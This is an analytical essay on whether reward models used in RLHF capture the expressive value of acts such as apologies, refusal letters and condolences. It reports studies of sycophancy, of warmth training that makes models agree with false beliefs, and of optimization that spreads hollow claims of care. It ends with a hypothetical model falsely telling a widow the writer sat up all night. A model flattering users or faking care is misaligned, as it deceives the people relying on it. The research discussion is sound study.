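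Reclaimed words can also hurt. PsyPost's *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* describes research in which reclaimed homophobic language distressed minority listeners and made prejudice seem more normal to the majority. A platform that protects every friendly use of a slur therefore serves members of the targeted group who want to say the word, but not those who never want to read it again.

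A platform can also express something by leaving abuse up. In May 2025 an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video condemning a racist incident in the street. Someone replied with a comment that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people and looked forward to having "glorious fun" with them. Sixty-two people reported the comment. The Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* recounts that Meta's classifiers identified the comment but took no action, and that human reviewers left it up after users appealed. Meta removed it in July, after the Board selected the case.

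Most reasons to remove such a comment concern its effects, since it could frighten people or encourage an attack. But if only those 62 people would ever have seen it, deleting it would have prevented very little, and they would still have had good reason to object to Meta's decision to leave it up. Anderson and Pildes hold that even silence can be an expressive harm, and Meta went further than silence by considering the complaint and rejecting it.

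## Whether reward models capture expressive value

A benefits office's score can include hearings only if the office decides to count them. A reward model might avoid this problem because it learns what people value from their choices. If raters consistently preferred answers that treated someone with respect, the model could learn to score respect highly even though nobody had defined respect.

When a rater picks the better of two answers, A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward model's scores for them, r(A) and r(B), into a prediction of that choice:

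P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted share of raters who choose A is the logistic function of A's lead in score. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts 73 per cent for A, and a lead of 3 predicts 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters compare two letters refusing Marta's claim. One states the savings limit and how much she has saved. The other adds that the office has carefully considered her circumstances. If 75 of 100 raters pick the letter with the extra sentence, it should score about 1.1 points higher, because the raters favoured it by three to one and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 1.1 and 0 make the same prediction as 101.1 and 100.

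For this kind of training to preserve an act's expressive value, raters have to be able to see what gives the act its meaning, such as who performs it, why, and what happened beforehand. The reward model's scores then have to match the raters' judgments, and the system trained on those scores has to keep performing the act instead of finding an easier way to score well.

### What raters can see

The extra sentence in Marta's letter may be false, but a rater who sees only the letters can't tell. Suppose two applicants receive identical letters, but an official studied one applicant's file and nobody opened the other's. A reward model whose only input is the letter must give both the same score. If nine in ten people would rather get the letter from the official who read the file, that letter should score 2.2 points higher, but collecting more comparisons between letters would not produce that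 difference.

Telling the raters about the history solves only part of the problem. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request, as described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). If the request mentions that nobody opened Marta's file, raters can mark down the letter that claims careful consideration, and the reward model can learn to penalise the false claim. But both letters then have the same history, so raters never compare a letter that follows a real reading with one that doesn't, and their choices don't show how much the reading was worth. To teach the model the value of the reading, developers would have to make the history part of each answer.

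Experiments suggest that people care whether AI helped write a personal message. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked participants to imagine receiving a message. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of it. The label lowered the sender's average warmth rating from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks, but did not lower it for bragging. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote all the messages, including the unlabelled ones, and participants who saw no label took its apology as evidence of a friend's warmth.

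A general prejudice against AI would probably have hurt the braggers too. Khadpe and colleagues conclude instead that the label makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether good or bad. This fits an expressive explanation, since an apology someone wrote unaided seems to show more regret. But people also have a practical reason to want such evidence, because a friend who is really sorry is less likely to let them down again.

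People also care about effort. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought people who used AI were less caring and less authentic, particularly if they used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows, and even if they had finished the text themselves and been honest about using AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a reader who learned that 30 per cent of a letter of encouragement came from AI replied that they had just wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice".

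An article from the Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, argues that the problem isn't specifically the lack of a human author. Students might be just as disappointed to learn that their university had paid a freelancer to express its sympathy, because the freelancer has no part in their relationship with the university. If that is right, a reward model that simply favoured human authors would still miss what people care about.

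Raters who see only text can still judge some of what it expresses. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read emotional social media posts, either the originals or versions that AI systems had passed to one another about a hundred times. The average rating for how genuine a post seemed fell from 5.25 to 3.72 for milder posts and from 6.02 to 4.74 for more intense ones. A reward model could learn to recognise the cues that had disappeared, but a language model can also learn to produce them. AI-written messages have made people feel more heard than human ones when the source wasn't labelled.

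### What the scores track

Even if raters know everything relevant, a reward model's scores may not follow their judgments. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of ten publicly available reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where users see pairs of things, people or concepts and choose which to rank higher. The site had about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. Each reward model scored every item as an answer to the question of what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever.

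People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the models was 320. "Gravity" came 7th among people and also averaged 320 among the models. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, and other emotional words, such as "Hope" and "Happiness", also scored well. One model ranked "Sports bra" first. A typical model put a random pair of items in the same order as people did about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

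An average rank can mislead. If nine models had ranked "Universe" 20th and one had ranked it 3,020th, the average would also be 320. The human rankings come from EloEverything volunteers, who don't represent the public and have no particular incentive to answer truthfully. They see pictures, which the reward models don't. Some items had appeared in thousands of comparisons, but others in only six. The volunteers and the models also faced different questions. Someone could rank the universe above everything else and still answer "unconditional love" when asked for the greatest thing ever.

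More importantly, these rankings cover things rather than acts. A high score for "Compassion" doesn't show that a reward model would score a compassionate act above a good imitation of one, because a model that had learned to reward only the outward signs of care would also give words of feeling high scores.

The ranking of "Black people" is more directly about expression. People ranked the term about 200th, but its average rank across the models was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that mentions of such groups appear too often in the rejected answers in data meant to prevent harm, so the models learned to penalise the name itself. A language model trained toward these scores might avoid mentioning Black people even where leaving them out was insulting, much as moderation software has flagged harmless posts for containing the word "gay".

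Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, and some of what the reward model favours can come from that language model rather than from human raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models based on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom". The difference was already present in the original language models, and it remained when the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same human choices.

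No one seems to have published a test of whether reward models track expressive value. The closest experiments test whether language models acting as judges score a text differently when its supposed author changes. Developers sometimes use such judges instead of a separate reward model.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of passages in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retold one story in many styles. They asked 556 people and 13 language models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched a given style. With correct labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 per cent of the time. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be the human one, people chose it 61.5 per cent of the time. For the language models, the figures were 29.8 and 64.1 per cent, so swapping the labels shifted their choices about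 two and a half times as much.

That is not good evidence that the models appreciate human effort, because who wrote a passage has no bearing on how well it matches a style. The models may have learned a human bias in training and exaggerated it.

Newer models are also sensitive to labels, but less consistently. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had three current models give the writing in four documents a mark out of 10, changing only the filename. A filename that credited an AI, compared with a neutral one or one containing a man's name, lowered the average mark from OpenAI's model by 0.09 points and from Google's by 0.20, but raised Anthropic's by 0.12. The effects also varied between documents, and for one of them, changing the filename moved the average mark from Anthropic's model by as much as 0.85 points. A judge this sensitive to filenames might well score a condolence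 letter higher if a note said a friend had written it, but it might do the same for parking instructions, where the writer's identity matters much less.

### When training rewards the signs of care

Suppose a language model drafts refusal letters and includes the sentence about careful consideration in a tenth of them. The raters' three-to-one preference gave that sentence a lead of 1.1. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

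original probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the developers optimize. When β is 1, the odds that a letter includes the sentence triple, so it appears in 25 per cent of letters. When β is 3, it appears in 75 per cent, and when β is 5, in 96 per cent. Nobody has read a single extra file.

Shapira and colleagues studied a similar effect in sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement on the questions where agreeing replies had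 scored higher, and to more correction on the others.

Optimizing therefore made honest replies more common where the scores favoured honesty. The problem probably came from the raters, who may pick whichever reply feels more supportive, or may share the user's mistake.

Flattery can win most comparisons without scoring higher, because the scores also reflect the size of the majority in each pair. If 60 per cent of raters choose the agreeing reply in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1 per cent do in the tenth, the correcting replies will score slightly higher on average. Similarly, a few cases of hollow sympathy that nearly everyone found repulsive could outweigh many that raters mildly liked, but only if the raters knew that the sympathy was hollow.

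Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. The method depends on a program that reliably detects agreement. A detector for hollow sympathy would be much harder to build, because the same words can be sincere in one letter and hollow in another.

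Training a model to sound caring can also make it worse at helping people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026) rewrote the answers in real conversations to sound warmer, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on them. On average, the warmer models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on ordinary questions, and 11.9 points more often when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a user who was feeling down thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

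Three models trained to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone probably didn't cause the errors. The warm models learned by imitating examples, not from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show what raters would reward. But it shows how signs of care can appear without care. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, and someone who really had good intentions would usually correct the mistake.

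Flattery may also discourage other people's expressive acts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or other harms. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone. Presumably some of them would otherwise have apologised. Raters who ask only which reply would please the user will miss this loss, because the person owed the apology isn't part of the conversation.

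AI systems also apologise on their own behalf. According to *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on the subject, a sincere-sounding apology makes people like a system more and feel more satisfied with it. Casual and emotional language, including humour, can make an apology seem more sincere. In research the review describes, people were dissatisfied with a chatbot's apology because it seemed unnatural. If a company trained a chatbot on such reactions, the chatbot's apologies would probably sound less formulaic, whether or not anyone there regretted the mistake or fixed it.

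Better scores can't fully solve this if apologies lose some of their worth when people make them for a reward.

### Representing why people value something

Some researchers want AI systems to learn more than which answer people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences miss the "thick" content of human values. A thick concept both describes and evaluates something. When we call a letter respectful, we praise it and describe how it treats the reader, whereas calling it better than another letter only ranks it higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single scale can compare all our values.

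They propose that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a standard for benefits letters could forbid the office from claiming that it had considered someone's circumstances unless an official had considered them. The rule would hold even if three quarters of raters liked the claim.

The argument is philosophical, and the paper doesn't test a system built on it. A defender of preferences could reply that the raters would have rejected the false claim if they had known the facts, so the office needs better-informed raters, not a new theory. That is a good reply about Marta's letter, but it would not help where raters agree on the facts and cannot put the values at stake on one scale. Negotiated standards also have a weakness, because claimants who badly need money may have little bargaining power.

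In 2025 Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe and others argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* for "thick models of value", which would have more structure than a ranking or a loose description, so that a system could tell a lasting value from a passing preference. An earlier experiment suggests how this might work. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a language model interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The model described each person's value as a list of things to pay attention to, and participants judged which values were wiser. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well.

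That is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a process that doesn't lead to better treatment. The interviewer was also a language model, which could have influenced how people described their values.

The reasons behind a value matter most when circumstances change. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that programs that learn our values need to represent both that we value an outcome and why. Suppose two people both want the benefits office to keep its hearings, one because they prevent mistakes and the other because they show respect. Their choices would look identical at first. If software then eliminated the mistakes, the first person could give up the hearings, but the second would still want them.

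People's wording can help separate such reasons. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. Her choice alone could mean she likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, but her wording suggests that the airline matters more. A program that used such clues was 12 per cent more accurate than programs that used the wording only to identify a flight.

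Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tried to build a reward from each person's idea of respect. Twenty-one participants watched a simulated agent pick apples on a small grid, where it owned one of four orchards and other agents owned the rest. The participants said whether the agent was behaving respectfully and why. The system used a language model to guess what they were basing this on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and to suggest other things to consider, such as whether it picked up garbage. It then used their answers to judge new behaviour. The participants had very different ideas of respect, and the system captured each person's idea more accurately than simpler systems did.

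Unlike a judge that reads only finished text, this one sees what the agent did, so an agent that stole apples couldn't hide the theft with a polite note. But the participants were observers, and nobody asked the owners of the other orchards what they found respectful. A benefits office that used the same method could supply its own definition of respect, and the system might learn it accurately even if claimants found it insulting. The filename experiment also suggests that a written definition doesn't ensure that a language model will ignore everything else.

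### A test with condolence letters

A more direct test could use letters of condolence, which have little practical purpose. Suppose Ruth's husband has died and a neighbour sends her a letter. Researchers could keep the letter's wording the same and vary only the description of how the neighbour produced it.

| Stated author | Little effort by the neighbour | Much effort by the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
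| The neighbour | Wrote it in two minutes | Spent an evening writing it |
| A paid writer who never met Daniel | Signed the first draft | Spent an evening telling the writer about Daniel |
| An AI program | Signed the first draft | Spent an evening telling the program about Daniel |

People would see two versions at a time and choose which they would rather receive if they were Ruth. The researchers should report recently bereaved people's answers separately, since people who have received such letters may judge them differently. The researchers would then give the same pairs to reward models, with the history attached to each letter and not to the request.

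The Bradley–Terry formula makes the two sets of results comparable. If 80 per cent of people preferred the letter that took the neighbour an evening to the one that took him two minutes, a reward model that matched their judgment should score that letter about 1.4 higher. A difference of only 0.1 would predict a nearly even split. Since some reward models use larger scales than others, the researchers would first have to calibrate each one on ordinary pairs of answers for which they knew people's choices.

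If a reward model scored the paid writer's letter as highly as the neighbour's, and both far above the AI's, it would be favouring humans in general and not the person who knew Daniel. People might do the same, which would make the Prindle Institute's argument look weaker. The researchers should also include a text whose author shouldn't matter, such as directions to the funeral. If a model gave the neighbour's directions the same advantage as his condolences, its preference would not be specific to condolences. The researchers would need dozens of different letters, because label effects can vary so much between documents.

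People might favour the neighbour's own letter because someone who spends an evening writing one may also bring dinner. The researchers could weaken this practical reason by adding that he was moving abroad the next day. They could also tell a separate group that Ruth would never find out how he had produced the letter, and ask which version of events was better. Ruth would then read the same words and take the same comfort either way. If people still thought it better for the neighbour to have written the letter himself, they would be valuing something other than its effect on her.

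If a reward model passed these tests, the researchers could train a language model toward its scores and then have the neighbour ask that model for a condolence letter. The model might ask him what he remembered about Daniel and encourage him to write it in his own words. Or it might write the letter for him and tell Ruth that he had sat up all night trying to find the right words.
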